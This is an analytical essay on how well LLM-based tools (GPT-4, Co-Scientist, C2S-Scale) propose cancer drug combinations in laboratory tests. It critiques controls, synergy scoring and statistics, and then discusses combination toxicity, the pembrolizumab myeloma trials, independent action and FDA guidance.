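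| Allopurinol + chloroquine | Lead | −1.87 |
| Celecoxib + quinacrine | Lead | −2.21 |
| Fulvestrant + palbociclib | Positive control | −2.59 |
| Memantine + niclosamide | Lead | −2.61 |
| Disulfiram + cimetidine | Lead | −3.06 |
| Allopurinol + omeprazole | Negative control | −3.85 |
| Atorvastatin + metronidazole | Lead | −4.84 |
| Diphenhydramine + cetirizine | Negative control | −9.25 |

Three leads scored above both positive controls, the result that Abdel-Rehim and colleagues emphasise. They conclude that LLMs are a valuable source of scientific hypotheses.

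### Whether the controls were fair

A positive control should show that the experiment can detect an effect that is known to exist. Doctors treat breast cancer with doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide, but cyclophosphamide only becomes active after liver enzymes convert it, and a dish of breast cells contains no liver cells. In this study, cyclophosphamide alone had no significant effect on either cell line. Adding an inactive drug to doxorubicin should give an HSA score of about zero, and this pair scored 1.02. So beating this control meant little more than scoring above zero. Laboratories can avoid the problem by using a form of cyclophosphamide that doesn't need the liver, such as 4-hydroperoxycyclophosphamide.

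The other positive control, fulvestrant plus palbociclib, did even worse. The FDA approved the pair for some advanced breast cancers in 2016, but it scored −2.59, below nine of the 12 leads. Palbociclib mainly stops cells from dividing, so a short test of cell viability may miss much of its benefit. An assay that fails to detect a combination that helps patients isn't a good standard for judging new combinations.

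Abdel-Rehim and colleagues acknowledge that it might have been wiser to choose the controls themselves, but judge that GPT-4 did a fair job. GPT-4's explanations contained warning signs. They attributed cimetidine's expected benefit to reduced gastric acid and furosemide's to reduced sodium reabsorption in the kidney, but the experiments used cells in a dish, with no stomach or kidney present. GPT-4 also put allopurinol in one of the leads, then chose it for a negative control on the grounds that it shouldn't affect MCF7 cells.

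The negative controls indicate the size of the measurement error. Two drugs that do nothing should score about zero or slightly less, because HSA subtracts the better of two measurements, which is usually a little too high by chance. If each measurement has a standard error of 5 points, this bias is about −2.8, which could explain most of the −3.85 but not the −9.25. Either the random error was much larger than 5 points, or something went wrong in those wells. Either way, it is hard to tell a lead with a score of 4.83 from one that does nothing.

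Random error could also produce the main result. Suppose that the 12 leads and the two positive controls all had exactly the same true effect, so that only measurement error determined their order. The chance that leads would take the first three places is

$$\frac{12}{14} \times \frac{11}{13} \times \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.60$$

### How many leads succeeded

The number of successes depends on the rule, and the published results allow several:

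| Rule for success | Leads that meet it |
|---|---|
| Synergy somewhere in the grid of doses | 10 of 12 |
| Score above fulvestrant + palbociclib | 9 of 12 |
| Score above zero | 5 of 12 |
| Score above both positive controls | 3 of 12 |
| Score above 10 | 0 of 12 |

The last rule comes from SynergyFinder, whose user guide describes scores between −10 and 10 as likely additive and only those above 10 as likely synergistic.

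Scores below 10 are easy to reach under HSA even if the drugs don't interact. If the better drug kills 40% of the cells and its partner independently kills 8% of the remaining 60%, the Bliss excess is zero, but the HSA excess is 4.8 points, almost exactly the score of the top lead.

The comparison with non-cancerous cells was also inconclusive. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues report that eight of the 12 leads had a higher HSA score in MCF7 than in MCF10A, but their table shows this for only seven. The eighth is probably the positive control. Seven of 12 could easily be chance, since 12 coin tosses would give at least seven heads 39% of the time.

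The single-drug tests were more informative. At doses below 25 micromolar, six of the 18 non-control drugs harmed the cancer cells (MCF7) and eight harmed the non-cancerous cells (MCF10A). Niclosamide was about 11 times as potent against the non-cancerous cells. The study's most interesting laboratory result is probably that disulfiram, tested by itself, halved the viability of the cancer cells at 0.2 micromolar but did not do so in the non-cancerous cells even at 25 micromolar.

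### The second round

The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of its four new proposals had positive scores: disulfiram with fulvestrant (1.81), disulfiram with quinacrine (1.53) and mebendazole with quinacrine (0.56). Disulfiram with mebendazole scored −2.49. This is a higher success rate than in the first round, when five of 12 leads had positive scores, but at least three of the four would be positive about 20% of the time even if the new pairs were no better than the old ones. When the researchers asked for a third set, GPT-4 recommended celecoxib with quinacrine, which they had already tested, with a score of −2.21.

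The repeated measurements are better evidence. Three leads from the first round scored above zero again, and disulfiram with simvastatin rose from 3.29 to 4.75. This pair probably kills slightly more cells than disulfiram alone. Its best three-by-three block of doses scored 10.58, the only score above 10 in the study. However, picking the best block after seeing the results will raise any pair's score.

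The researchers did not retest the top lead, itraconazole with atenolol. The highest of 12 noisy scores is the most likely to fall on a second measurement, because random error usually helps a pair rank first. GPT-4's rationale for this pair was wrong. It wrote that itraconazole would disrupt the cells' membranes, presumably because the drug blocks production of ergosterol, a component of fungal membranes. Human cells don't make ergosterol, and GPT-4 answered this correctly when the researchers asked.

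Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that scientists always start from hypotheses that may be false, and that even an LLM's hallucination can be useful if an experiment can test it. They don't claim to have found a treatment. Their argument is a good reason to test GPT-4's leads, since the drugs were cheap and little was lost if a lead failed. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 is a valuable source of leads, because a random number generator also produces drug pairs that a laboratory can test. GPT-4 is valuable if its pairs succeed more often than the ones the laboratory would otherwise have chosen. The study can't show whether they do, because it included no random pairs and no pairs chosen by a pharmacologist.

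### Three successes out of twelve

Three successes out of 12 is a rate of 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 53%. Whether this is impressive depends on how often random pairs would succeed under the same rule:

| Success rate of random pairs | Chance that at least 3 of 12 random pairs succeed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 12% | 17% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 52% | 99% |

If random pairs rarely succeed, three successes are fairly strong evidence for the tool. But an HSA score above 1.02 is a lenient threshold, and 25% or more of random pairs could easily meet it, because many pairs of mildly toxic drugs would pass.

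Even if the experiment had included 12 random pairs and all of them had failed, the difference of three successes against none would not have been statistically significant (p = 0.22 in Fisher's exact test). A laboratory needs about 100 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 25% from one of 10%.

Random pairs drawn from the 19 drugs in GPT-4's 12 leads, which make 171 possible pairs, would test whether GPT-4 is good at matching partners. Drawing the pairs from all approved drugs instead would also test whether it is good at finding active drugs. It may well be better at finding active drugs than at matching them, since 12 of the 18 non-control drugs were toxic to MCF7 cells at some dose, but most of the pairs scored below zero.

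### Co-Scientist and the experts who filtered its list

Co-Scientist is a group of LLM agents that write hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Its developers had it look for new uses of 2,300 approved drugs in 34 types of cancer, or about 78,000 drug-cancer pairs. They chose acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer, for laboratory tests.

Press accounts of this work mention 30 candidates. According to the preprint, *Towards an AI co-scientist* by Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), the team showed expert oncologists 30 top-ranked hypotheses, each about a single drug rather than a combination. The oncologists picked five drugs for laboratory testing, and three of those (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the viability of leukaemia cells. Some of the hypotheses weren't new, because the team allowed drugs that others had already studied in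 AML.

The success rate of three in five reflects the work of both Co-Scientist and the oncologists. The oncologists chose five drugs from the list of 30, favouring those that act on several pathways linked to relapse and resistance, and nobody tested the other 25. If 12 of the 30 were active, five drugs drawn at random would include at least three active ones about 30% of the time, so the oncologists' selection may have helped a lot or not at all. Testing five of the rejected drugs as well would have been a cheap first check of whether it helped.

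Six oncologists gave high ratings to 78 of Co-Scientist's research proposals, but another oncologist had already removed the implausible ones. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that this screening may partly explain the ratings.

A drug that is active in a dish may also work poorly or cause serious harm in patients. Binimetinib had already shown limited efficacy in a phase II trial in patients with heavily pretreated AML. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the journal version, explains that Co-Scientist instead proposed the drug as a first treatment. But the paper later presents frail, heavily pretreated patients as a promising niche for binimetinib, and they seem very similar to the patients in that trial. Cerivastatin's manufacturer withdrew it from the market in 2001 after patients died of severe muscle breakdown.

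In a second test, the developers asked for drugs with no previous evidence in AML. Experts picked three from the ranked list, and only KIRA6 had a clear effect. (KIRA6 is a laboratory compound and not an approved drug, so "repurposing" is a generous description.) The table gives the concentration that halved cell viability or growth, so a lower number means a more potent drug:

| Cell line | Preprint, 2025 | Journal article, 2026 |
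|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (AML) | 13 nM (in KG-1) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (AML) | – | 144 nM |
| TK6 (not AML) | – | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (AML) | 817 nM | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (AML) | 517 nM | 1,750 nM |

The article highlights the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and TK6. But KIRA6 was less potent in two of the four leukaemia lines than in TK6, by almost tenfold in MOLM-13. The preprint has no results for KIRA6 in TK6, so its readers couldn't have noticed this. The value for MOLM-13 also more than tripled between the two versions, which is a good reason to have a second laboratory repeat the measurements.

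### Seven combinations in two leukaemia lines

Co-Scientist also proposed combinations. A clinician spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the results and choosing what to test. The laboratory measured five pairs and two triplets. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* classifies them as follows:

| Combination | Synergy in MOLM-13? | Synergy in KG-1a? |
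|---|---|---|
| Palbociclib + selinexor | Yes | Yes |
| JNJ-64619178 + selinexor + SNDX-5613 | Yes | Yes |
| JNJ-64619178 + selinexor | Yes | Mixed |
| JNJ-64619178 + SNDX-5613 | Yes | Mixed |
| JQ1 + olaparib + MSA-2 | Yes | No |
| Venetoclax + pinometostat | Mixed | Yes |
| CB-839 + sulfasalazine | No | No |

Five of the seven combinations were synergistic in MOLM-13 and three in KG-1a, but only two in both. Reporting only the MOLM-13 results would give a success rate of 71%, while requiring synergy in both cell lines would give 29%.

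These results are more convincing than GPT-4's in one respect, because the laboratory tested the pairs with the combination index, which is usually stricter than HSA. The index compares the doses in the pair with those that simple addition predicts. The laboratory also repeated each experiment three times. Palbociclib and selinexor are probably synergistic in these cells.

The triplets are harder to interpret. JNJ-64619178 was already synergistic with selinexor and with SNDX-5613 in MOLM-13, so the triplet may have worked because of those pairs. To show that the third drug helps, the laboratory would have to compare the triplet with the best pair. The published plots also show the largest positive interaction at any dose of the third drug, which makes the triplets look better than an average across doses would.

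As with the single drugs, the laboratory did not test the seven combinations on healthy cells or compare them with combinations that a leukaemia specialist had proposed without the tool. It tested them only in leukaemia cells, so it is unknown whether they would spare healthy ones. A specialist might have chosen some of the same drugs, since venetoclax is a standard AML drug and the FDA has approved SNDX-5613, under the name revumenib, for some acute leukaemias.

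Other users may not repeat the clinician's work. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) announces that individual researchers will get access to the system and that they are responsible for any decisions they make with its output. A researcher who tests the top-ranked suggestions without an experienced oncologist's help shouldn't expect to match the published success rates.

The AML results come from cell lines. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the article, says the treatments still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment. The binimetinib trial came before Co-Scientist, so it wasn't a follow-up to the tool's lead.

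### C2S-Scale and silmitasertib

C2S-Scale, from Google and Yale University, represents a cell as a "sentence" of gene names, ordered by how active each gene is, so that an LLM can learn from measurements of cells as it would from text. According to *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B*, a summary of the research, the model was trained on data from more than 50 million human and mouse cells, along with biological text.

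The developers wanted a drug that would make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on the surface, a process called antigen presentation, and immune cells inspect the fragments. Interferon, an immune signalling protein, increases this display, but tumours often contain too little of it. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how the developers simulated the effects of over 4,000 drugs on both patient samples with some interferon activity and cell lines with no immune context. They looked for drugs that increased antigen presentation only in the patient samples.

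Silmitasertib, which blocks a protein called CK2, showed a large difference between the settings. The team then tested it in human neuroendocrine cells, a type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on antigen presentation, a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect, and the two together increased it by roughly 50%. The paper *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* describes this as confirming the model's hypothesis.

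The model had predicted that the drug would work with interferon and do little without it. The experiment also tested each ingredient alone, and it could have contradicted either part of the prediction. Because the prediction was unusually specific, the result is more persuasive than a small positive synergy score.

The size of the benefit is less clear because Azizi and Perozzi don't say what the 50% is relative to. Suppose untreated cells have an antigen level of 100 and interferon alone raises it to 120. Adding silmitasertib raises it by another 30, to 150, if the 50% is relative to untreated cells, or by another 60, to 180, if it is relative to interferon alone. The experiment measured how much antigen the cells display, not whether immune cells then kill them.

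The announcement describes one laboratory success and doesn't report how many of the model's other predictions the team tested. The success would be impressive if the team had tested only that prediction, but not if it had tested 40. The claim of novelty is also fairly narrow. Between 10% and 30% of the model's hits were already in the literature, and researchers already knew that CK2 affects the immune system. According to Azizi and Perozzi, no earlier publication had reported that silmitasertib increases antigen presentation. Similarly, Co-Scientist's review of KIRA6 noted that researchers had already studied the drug's target in AML, and rated the idea as moderately novel.

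In October 2025, teams at Yale were studying the mechanism and testing further predictions. The announcement presents animal and patient studies as future steps.

### A better test

A laboratory that wants to know whether a tool helps it choose drug pairs could write this plan before starting:

> We will test 150 drug pairs in PANC-1 cells. The tool will pick 50, a pharmacologist will pick 50 without seeing the tool's list, and a script will draw 50 at random, all from the same list of drugs. We will measure each pair on a six-by-six grid of doses in three experiments on different days. A pair will count as a hit if its Bliss excess, averaged over the grid and the three experiments, is at least 10 points. The person who analyses the data will see code numbers instead of drug names and won't know how each pair was chosen. We will then test every hit, and an equal number of failures, in two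 more pancreatic cancer lines and one line of non-cancerous pancreatic cells. A second laboratory will repeat these measurements using our written protocol. We will publish the results for all 150 pairs.

The first stage takes 16,200 measurements, or about 43 plates with 384 wells each. If the true success rates are 24% for the tool and 5% for random choice, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It probably won't show whether the tool is better than the pharmacologist, because that difference is likely to be smaller. If an expert normally filters the tool's list, the laboratory should also test some of the pairs that the expert rejects.

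Fixing the rule for success in advance prevents researchers from choosing it after they see the results. GPT-4's 12 leads can have anywhere from zero to ten successes, depending on the rule. The plan should also fix the range of doses, since a pair can look synergistic at one concentration and antagonistic at another. *Quantitative ex vivo synergy profiling uncovers heterogeneous combination responses* (2026) found that synergy in the leukaemia line HL-60 varied with both the drugs and their concentrations. A six-by-six grid of doses covering the range patients can tolerate is much more informative than a few doses or a single fixed ratio.

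Repeating the experiment reduces false hits. In the earlier calculation of measurement error, about 7% of pairs with no true excess passed the cut-off by chance. Averaging three independent experiments lowers this to about 0.5%, so the 50 random pairs would probably produce no false hits instead of about three. Three wells on the same plate don't count as three independent experiments, because they share the same batch of cells and many of the same errors.

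Blinding matters even if a machine reads the plates. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes blinding as not applicable to the cell tests because they use automated readers. But people may still decide which wells to exclude, how to fit a curve, and whether a result counts as "synergistic" or "mixed". Hiding the drug names during these steps takes almost no effort.

Laboratory tests also need better controls than the ones GPT-4 chose. A positive control should be a drug pair that has already shown synergy in the same cells with the same assay. For negative controls, two pairs of inactive drugs are too few to show how much synergy scores vary when there is no effect, but a dozen would be enough.

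Retesting some failures alongside the hits shows how many good pairs the first stage missed. It also makes the second laboratory's results easier to interpret, because staff who receive only hits may expect every pair to work. Publishing the failures also helps later tools. Co-Scientist's developers list its lack of access to negative results as a limitation, and most laboratories that test AI leads could help by uploading a spreadsheet of theirs.

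### What newer models change

Newer models have since surpassed the ones all these systems used. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and Co-Scientist's tests used Gemini 2.0. Robin, an agent whose paper *Nature* published alongside Co-Scientist's, used o4-mini and Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia. Co-Scientist's developers expect substantial improvements from newer models, and its agents can run on any LLM.

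A current model would probably avoid the mistake about ergosterol and choose a better control than cyclophosphamide. It may also propose better drug pairs, but the published experiments can't show how much better, because they had no comparison groups to establish how good the old models were.

Laboratory tests will always lag behind the models. Co-Scientist's developers collected the research goals for their main computer evaluation by February 2025, and the article appeared in May 2026. A laboratory that follows the plan above can partly avoid this delay. Before publishing its 150 results, it can have each new model rank the same pairs, with web search turned off, and compare the rankings with the measurements. This takes an afternoon and no new cells. However, the 150 pairs might include only about 20 hits, which would reveal only large differences between models.

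## Judging toxicity and benefit before patients are treated

A laboratory hit shows that two drugs kill more cancer cells than expected at certain concentrations. Before anyone gives the pair to patients, a pharmacologist has to judge whether the drugs could reach those concentrations in people and how they would affect healthy organs. An oncologist also has to judge whether the combination would help patients live longer, which it can do even without synergy.

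### Why two tolerable drugs can be dangerous together

The simplest danger is that both drugs damage the same organ. Suppose a patient has 4,000 neutrophils (white blood cells that fight bacteria) per microlitre of blood, and each of two chemotherapies cuts the count by 60%. Either drug alone leaves 1,600, which most patients tolerate. Together they leave 640, and oncologists class anything below 1,000 as severe because infections become more likely. This can happen without any interaction between the drugs, as long as they act independently on the bone marrow, as the Bliss rule assumes they do on cancer cells.

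One drug can also change the other's level in the blood. Itraconazole and simvastatin, which were both among GPT-4's breast cancer leads, are a well-known example. The enzyme CYP3A4 normally breaks down most of a simvastatin dose before it reaches the general circulation, and itraconazole blocks that enzyme. Taking both can raise the amount of simvastatin in the blood more than tenfold, which can destroy muscle, so the two are contraindicated together. GPT-4 didn't propose this pair, but a tool that combines drugs from the same list easily could. A cell test wouldn't reveal the problem, because it doesn't include the liver's breakdown of the drugs and researchers set both concentrations.

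Doctors often lower the doses of a combination to reduce toxicity, but this can remove more benefit than the second drug adds. Suppose drug A helps 30% of patients at full dose and drug B helps 20%. Because the drugs share side effects, the doctor has to halve both doses, at which the drugs alone would help 15% and 10%. If responses to the two are unrelated, the pair helps 15 + 10 − 1.5 = 23.5% of patients, fewer than drug A alone at full dose.

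### From the dish to the bloodstream

Abdel-Rehim and colleagues found that simvastatin halved the viability of MCF7 breast cancer cells at 5.634 micromolar. Blood levels vary a lot between people, but after an ordinary 40 mg tablet the peak is typically around 10 nanograms per millilitre, which is the same as 10 micrograms per litre. A micromole of simvastatin weighs 418.6 micrograms, so the peak concentration is

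$$\frac{10\ \mu\text{g/L}}{418.6\ \mu\text{g}/\mu\text{mol}} \approx 0.024\ \mu\text{mol/L}$$

or 0.024 micromolar. The cells needed about 235 times as much. If blood levels rose in proportion to the dose, a patient would have to take 235 tablets a day. Even the tenfold increase from itraconazole would leave the level more than 20 times too low, while putting the patient's muscles at risk. And a patient who somehow reached 5.6 micromolar might not benefit, because simvastatin halved the viability of the non-cancerous breast cells at 7.17 micromolar, only slightly more.

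This comparison is rough. The true gap is probably larger, because proteins in the blood bind about 95% of simvastatin. But patients can take a drug for months, while cells in a dish get it for days, and a partner drug might lower the concentration needed. So the calculation doesn't rule out a useful pair that includes simvastatin, but anyone who proposes one should have to explain how it would work at a concentration that patients can reach.

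A laboratory can calculate the synergy score using only the wells where both drugs are at concentrations achievable in patients. In the GPT-4 study, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues tested doses of up to 25 micromolar, which they call quite high. A drug pair should rank lower if most of its synergy comes from doses this high.

### Pembrolizumab in multiple myeloma

A combination can also look promising in the laboratory and in early trials but still harm patients. Multiple myeloma is a cancer of plasma cells, the immune cells that make antibodies. Standard treatments include the steroid dexamethasone with lenalidomide or pomalidomide, two related drugs that stimulate the immune system. Pembrolizumab also helps the immune system attack tumours, by blocking PD-1, a protein that restrains immune cells. It was already approved for several other cancers.

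The case for adding pembrolizumab to the standard myeloma drugs was quite good. Myeloma cells carry PD-L1, a molecule that activates PD-1, a brake on immune cells, and lenalidomide reduces the amount of PD-L1. Oliva, Troia and colleagues (2018), in *Promises and Pitfalls in the Use of PD-1/PD-L1 Inhibitors*, describe an experiment that mixed patients' immune cells with myeloma cells. Lenalidomide made the immune cells kill more myeloma cells, and blocking the PD-1 pathway increased this effect further. In a 2016 conference abstract, printed in *31st Annual Meeting and Associated Programs*, the researchers behind one of the later trials wrote that pembrolizumab "may thus act synergistically" with lenalidomide's class of drugs.

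Two early trials, neither with a control group, seemed to support this. Pembrolizumab with lenalidomide and dexamethasone shrank the disease in 20 of 40 patients. With pomalidomide instead of lenalidomide, 29 of 48 patients responded, according to *Modulating PD-L1 expression in multiple myeloma*.

Merck, which makes pembrolizumab, then ran two randomised phase III trials that compared standard treatment with and without it. FDA (2017) published the interim results:

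| | KEYNOTE-183 | KEYNOTE-185 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 249, after at least two earlier treatments | 301, newly diagnosed and unable to have a transplant |
| Standard treatment | Pomalidomide + dexamethasone | Lenalidomide + dexamethasone |
| Median follow-up | 8.1 months | 6.6 months |
| Deaths with and without pembrolizumab | 29 and 21 | 19 and 9 |
| Hazard ratio for death (95% interval) | 1.61 (0.91 to 2.85) | 2.06 (0.93 to 4.55) |
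| Response rate with and without | 34% and 40% | 64% and 62% |
| Severe toxicity with and without | 83% and 65% | 72% and 50% |

The hazard ratio compares the rates of death in the two groups, so 2.06 means patients on pembrolizumab died at about twice the rate of the others. Merck stopped enrolling patients on 12 June 2017, on the advice of an external data monitoring committee. On 3 July, the FDA required all patients in these trials to stop receiving pembrolizumab.

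Each interval includes 1, so neither trial alone rules out chance. Combining the two results, weighted by their precision, gives a hazard ratio of 1.75 with an interval from 1.10 to 2.78. This probably overstates the harm somewhat, because trials that stop early for a bad result tend to stop when chance has made the result look worse than it is. But the causes of death also point to toxicity. Oliva and colleagues counted 26 deaths from adverse events with pembrolizumab and 11 without it, compared with 22 and 19 deaths from myeloma. Adverse events therefore account for 15 of the 18 extra deaths. They included inflammation of the heart muscle, heart failure, sepsis and a severe skin reaction, with no single pattern explaining them all.

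The tumour measurements gave little warning of harm. In KEYNOTE-185, the hazard ratio for the cancer getting worse was 0.55, which if anything favoured pembrolizumab, although the confidence interval was very wide. Oliva and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 1.22 for progression-free survival, which also counts patients who die before their myeloma gets worse, for example from heart failure.

### What a tool could have known in 2016

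A drug-combination hypothesis tool would probably have ranked this combination highly, since the literature contained a plausible mechanism, cell experiments that suggested synergy and two encouraging trials. A careful one could also have found a reason for doubt. Drugs that block PD-1 did nothing visible against myeloma by themselves. Nivolumab, a similar drug, produced no responses in 27 patients. *Update on PD-1/PD-L1 Inhibitors in Multiple Myeloma* reports none in 30 patients who took pembrolizumab alone. If such drugs shrank the disease in even 10% of patients, the chance of seeing no responses in 57 would be about 0.2%. (Oliva and colleagues write that no data exist on pembrolizumab alone, so a tool that retrieved only their review would have missed this.)

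That is a reason to doubt the benefit, but it isn't evidence that the combination would kill people. A benefit that depends entirely on synergy should be tested in a small randomised trial before two large ones. One of the early trials reported two deaths from side effects among 51 patients, and without a control group nobody could tell whether that was unusual. If the true death rates over six to seven months were 13% and 6%, as in KEYNOTE-185, a trial would need about 270 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No software could have found that difference in the data available in 2016, because nobody had collected the data needed to show it.

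It is still unclear how much of the harm came from the drugs interacting. Sponsors later restarted some trials of PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs in myeloma after further safety reviews, according to *Checkpoint Inhibition in Myeloma*.

### How far AI can predict combination toxicity

Synergy models generally aren't designed to predict toxicity. An early example is the model in *Deep graph embedding for prioritizing synergistic anticancer drug combinations* (2019), which predicted synergy in lung cancer cell lines for two drugs with published reports of lung toxicity. The paper mentions these reports and counts the pair as a success. That is fair for a synergy benchmark but would be a serious mistake when choosing a treatment.

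Other models predict harmful interactions directly. Huang, Su and colleagues (2025) present one called MADRIGAL in *Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data*. It uses the drugs' structures, pathways and effects on cells to predict 953 clinical outcomes, and it predicted adverse interactions better than earlier models. This approach is useful because it can cover compounds that few patients have taken.

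But such models mostly learn from databases of known interactions and reported side effects, which record that a problem can occur but not how often, and oncologists need to know how often. Knowing that pembrolizumab can inflame the heart wouldn't have settled whether to run the myeloma trials, since doctors accept that risk in melanoma. Side effect reports are also hard to interpret because people with advanced cancer have many symptoms and take many drugs, and a new pair of drugs has no reports at all.

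A better target for prediction would be the share of patients with severe side effects, compared with a simple baseline that assumes the drugs cause them independently. In KEYNOTE-183, 65% of patients had severe toxicity on standard treatment. For independent side effects to raise this to 83%, pembrolizumab alone would have to cause severe toxicity in 51% of patients:

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.83}{1 - 0.65} \approx 0.51$$

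The same calculation for KEYNOTE-185 gives 44%. In the trial of pembrolizumab alone, only one severe side effect among 30 patients was related to the drug. That trial counted side effects more narrowly, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest the baseline would have badly underestimated the toxicity. A developer could test a model on dozens of past trials like these, using only information from before each trial, and report how often the model beats the baseline.

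Until developers publish such tests on cancer combinations, a team should use toxicity predictions only to flag pairs to examine more closely or drop. The absence of a predicted problem isn't evidence that a pair is safe, and neither is a constant safety score like CoDHy's 8 out of 10.

### Benefit without synergy

Pembrolizumab was supposed to make the other drugs work better, but most successful combinations don't seem to need this. Palmer and Sorger (2017), in *Combination Cancer Therapy Can Confer Benefit via Patient-to-Patient Variability*, revived an older idea called independent action. Under it, each patient does exactly as well on the combination as on the better of the two drugs alone. Here are five invented patients, with the number of months before their cancer gets worse:

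| Patient | Drug A alone | Drug B alone | Both drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 8 |

The median rises from 3 to 8 months, although no patient does better than they would have on the right single drug. Researchers might well report this as synergy.

Palmer and Sorger tested the idea against real trials by simulating patients. They drew each simulated patient's responses to drug A and drug B from the published single-drug results and kept the better one. In melanoma, the median time without progression was about 3 months on ipilimumab, 7 months on nivolumab, and nearly 13 months on both. The simulation gave 14 months if responses to the two drugs were unrelated, and nearly 13 with a weak correlation of 0.25. They chose that correlation partly because it fits, so the close match is weaker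 evidence for the idea.

Mice provide a more direct test, because researchers can implant the same patient's tumour in several animals and give each a different drug. In a set of tumours from 277 patients, the average correlation between responses to two drugs was 0.37. It was 0.28 for a chemotherapy and a targeted drug, and 0.51 for drugs with related targets. Palmer and Sorger picked random pairs of single drugs and credited each tumour with the better of its two responses. Except in melanoma, these simulated combinations did about as well as the combinations that researchers had chosen and tested.

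Later work has used a model in which the weaker drug also adds some benefit. *Additivity predicts the efficacy of most approved combination therapies for advanced cancer* (Hwangbo, Patterson and colleagues, 2023) applied this model to phase III trials published between 2014 and 2018 and to the approved combinations described earlier. The model predicted success for every combination that delayed progression and correctly predicted 78% of the failures. AACR's *Combination Therapies May Improve Outcomes* reports an analysis of combinations that include immunotherapies like pembrolizumab, in which independent action alone could explain the results of nearly every combination studied. Neither model requires synergy, but the two can be hard to tell apart because survival data from trials are often insufficient to distinguish types of drug interaction, according to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled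 Trials*.

### What this means for ranking drug pairs

If independent action is the usual reason that combinations help, a tool should look for two drugs that work in different patients. With response rates $a$ and $b$ and a correlation $r$ between responses, the share of patients who respond to at least one drug is

$$a + b - ab - r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

Without the last term, this is the Bliss formula applied to patients instead of cells. Suppose drug A helps 30% of patients. Drug B helps 20%, but its target is similar to drug A's, so responses to the two drugs have a correlation of 0.5, and the pair helps 35%. Drug C helps only 15%, but it is a better partner for drug A because responses to the two drugs are unrelated, and that pair helps about 40%.

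Single-drug data are enough to estimate these correlations. Testing 100 drugs alone at ten doses in 60 cell lines takes 60,000 measurements, compared with the 29.7 million calculated earlier for all their pairs. The cell lines have to be varied, because similar ones can't show which drugs work in different tumours. Plana, Palmer and Sorger recommend studying diverse panels of cancer models over studying synergy in unusually sensitive ones. A tool could rank pairs this way and subtract points for shared toxicities, but the correlations in cell lines would need to be checked against those in patients.

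Synergy does occur, and there are still good reasons to look for it. In the mouse data, melanomas treated with binimetinib plus ribociclib took five times as long to progress as independent action predicts. In one pancreatic cancer trial, fluorouracil and oxaliplatin gave medians of 1.5 and 1.9 months alone and 4.2 months together, where the simulation predicted 2.0. *Forgotten but Not Gone*, in The Medicine Maker, raises the possibility that large trials also hide synergy that occurs only in some types of tumour. Approved combinations were found with past methods, so they may be a poor guide to what a better search could find.

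Independent action is also wasteful. If drug A helps 30 of 100 patients, drug B helps 20 and the responses are unrelated, only 6 patients respond to both. The other 94 take at least one drug that gives them side effects without any benefit. A synergistic pair might help more of them or work at lower doses, provided that its toxicity to bone marrow isn't equally synergistic. Synergy is therefore worth reporting alongside the expected share of responders and the known toxicities, but it is a poor basis for ranking combinations on its own.

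### What FDA asks about each drug and its dose

A sponsor seeking approval for a new combination must show that every drug in it contributes. FDA's *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025), a draft guidance, recommends a factorial trial where feasible, with four groups that receive drug A, drug B, both, or standard care. If one drug does nothing by itself, three groups may be enough.

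FDA also accepts that data from outside a trial can sometimes replace one of its groups, for instance if the expected benefit is large and the disease follows a predictable course. It prefers data on individual patients from similar trials, and generally considers published summaries useful only for generating hypotheses. Many tools suggest combining two drugs already approved for other diseases. FDA still recommends a randomised trial for these combinations, although long experience with the drugs may make outside data more acceptable.

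FDA lists synergy among the acceptable reasons to develop a combination, but warns that preclinical studies don't necessarily predict activity in patients and that clinical data are usually the most compelling evidence. It also notes that measuring tumour response can give an early answer, but may not reveal that a drug fails to extend survival or shortens it. Delaying progression may not be enough for approval either. In November 2026, FDA declined to approve ivonescimab plus chemotherapy for a type of lung cancer because the trial of 438 patients hadn't shown a significant survival benefit (OncLive, *FDA Issues CRL to Ivonescimab Plus Chemo*, 2026).

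If patients got sick on a combination of ten drugs that hadn't been tested separately, nobody would know which ones to remove. Some researchers nevertheless think that testing each drug separately is a mistake. *MDACT*, a proposal to treat cancer with many repurposed drugs at once, points out that clavulanate doesn't kill bacteria by itself but makes the antibiotic amoxicillin work. This is a fair warning against discarding every drug that is inactive alone, though a trial with three groups would have shown clavulanate's value. *MDACT* also cites R-CHOP, a five-drug treatment that produces complete responses in most patients with certain lymphomas. This is weaker support, because the analysis that *MDACT* quotes attributes R-CHOP's success to "independently effective drugs".

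FDA's *Oncology Center of Excellence Guidance Documents*, whose newest entry dates from May 2026, still lists the guidance as a draft. *Stakeholders seek clarity from FDA on cancer drug combo guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that drugmakers and research groups have asked the agency to explain more fully how it will judge each drug's contribution.

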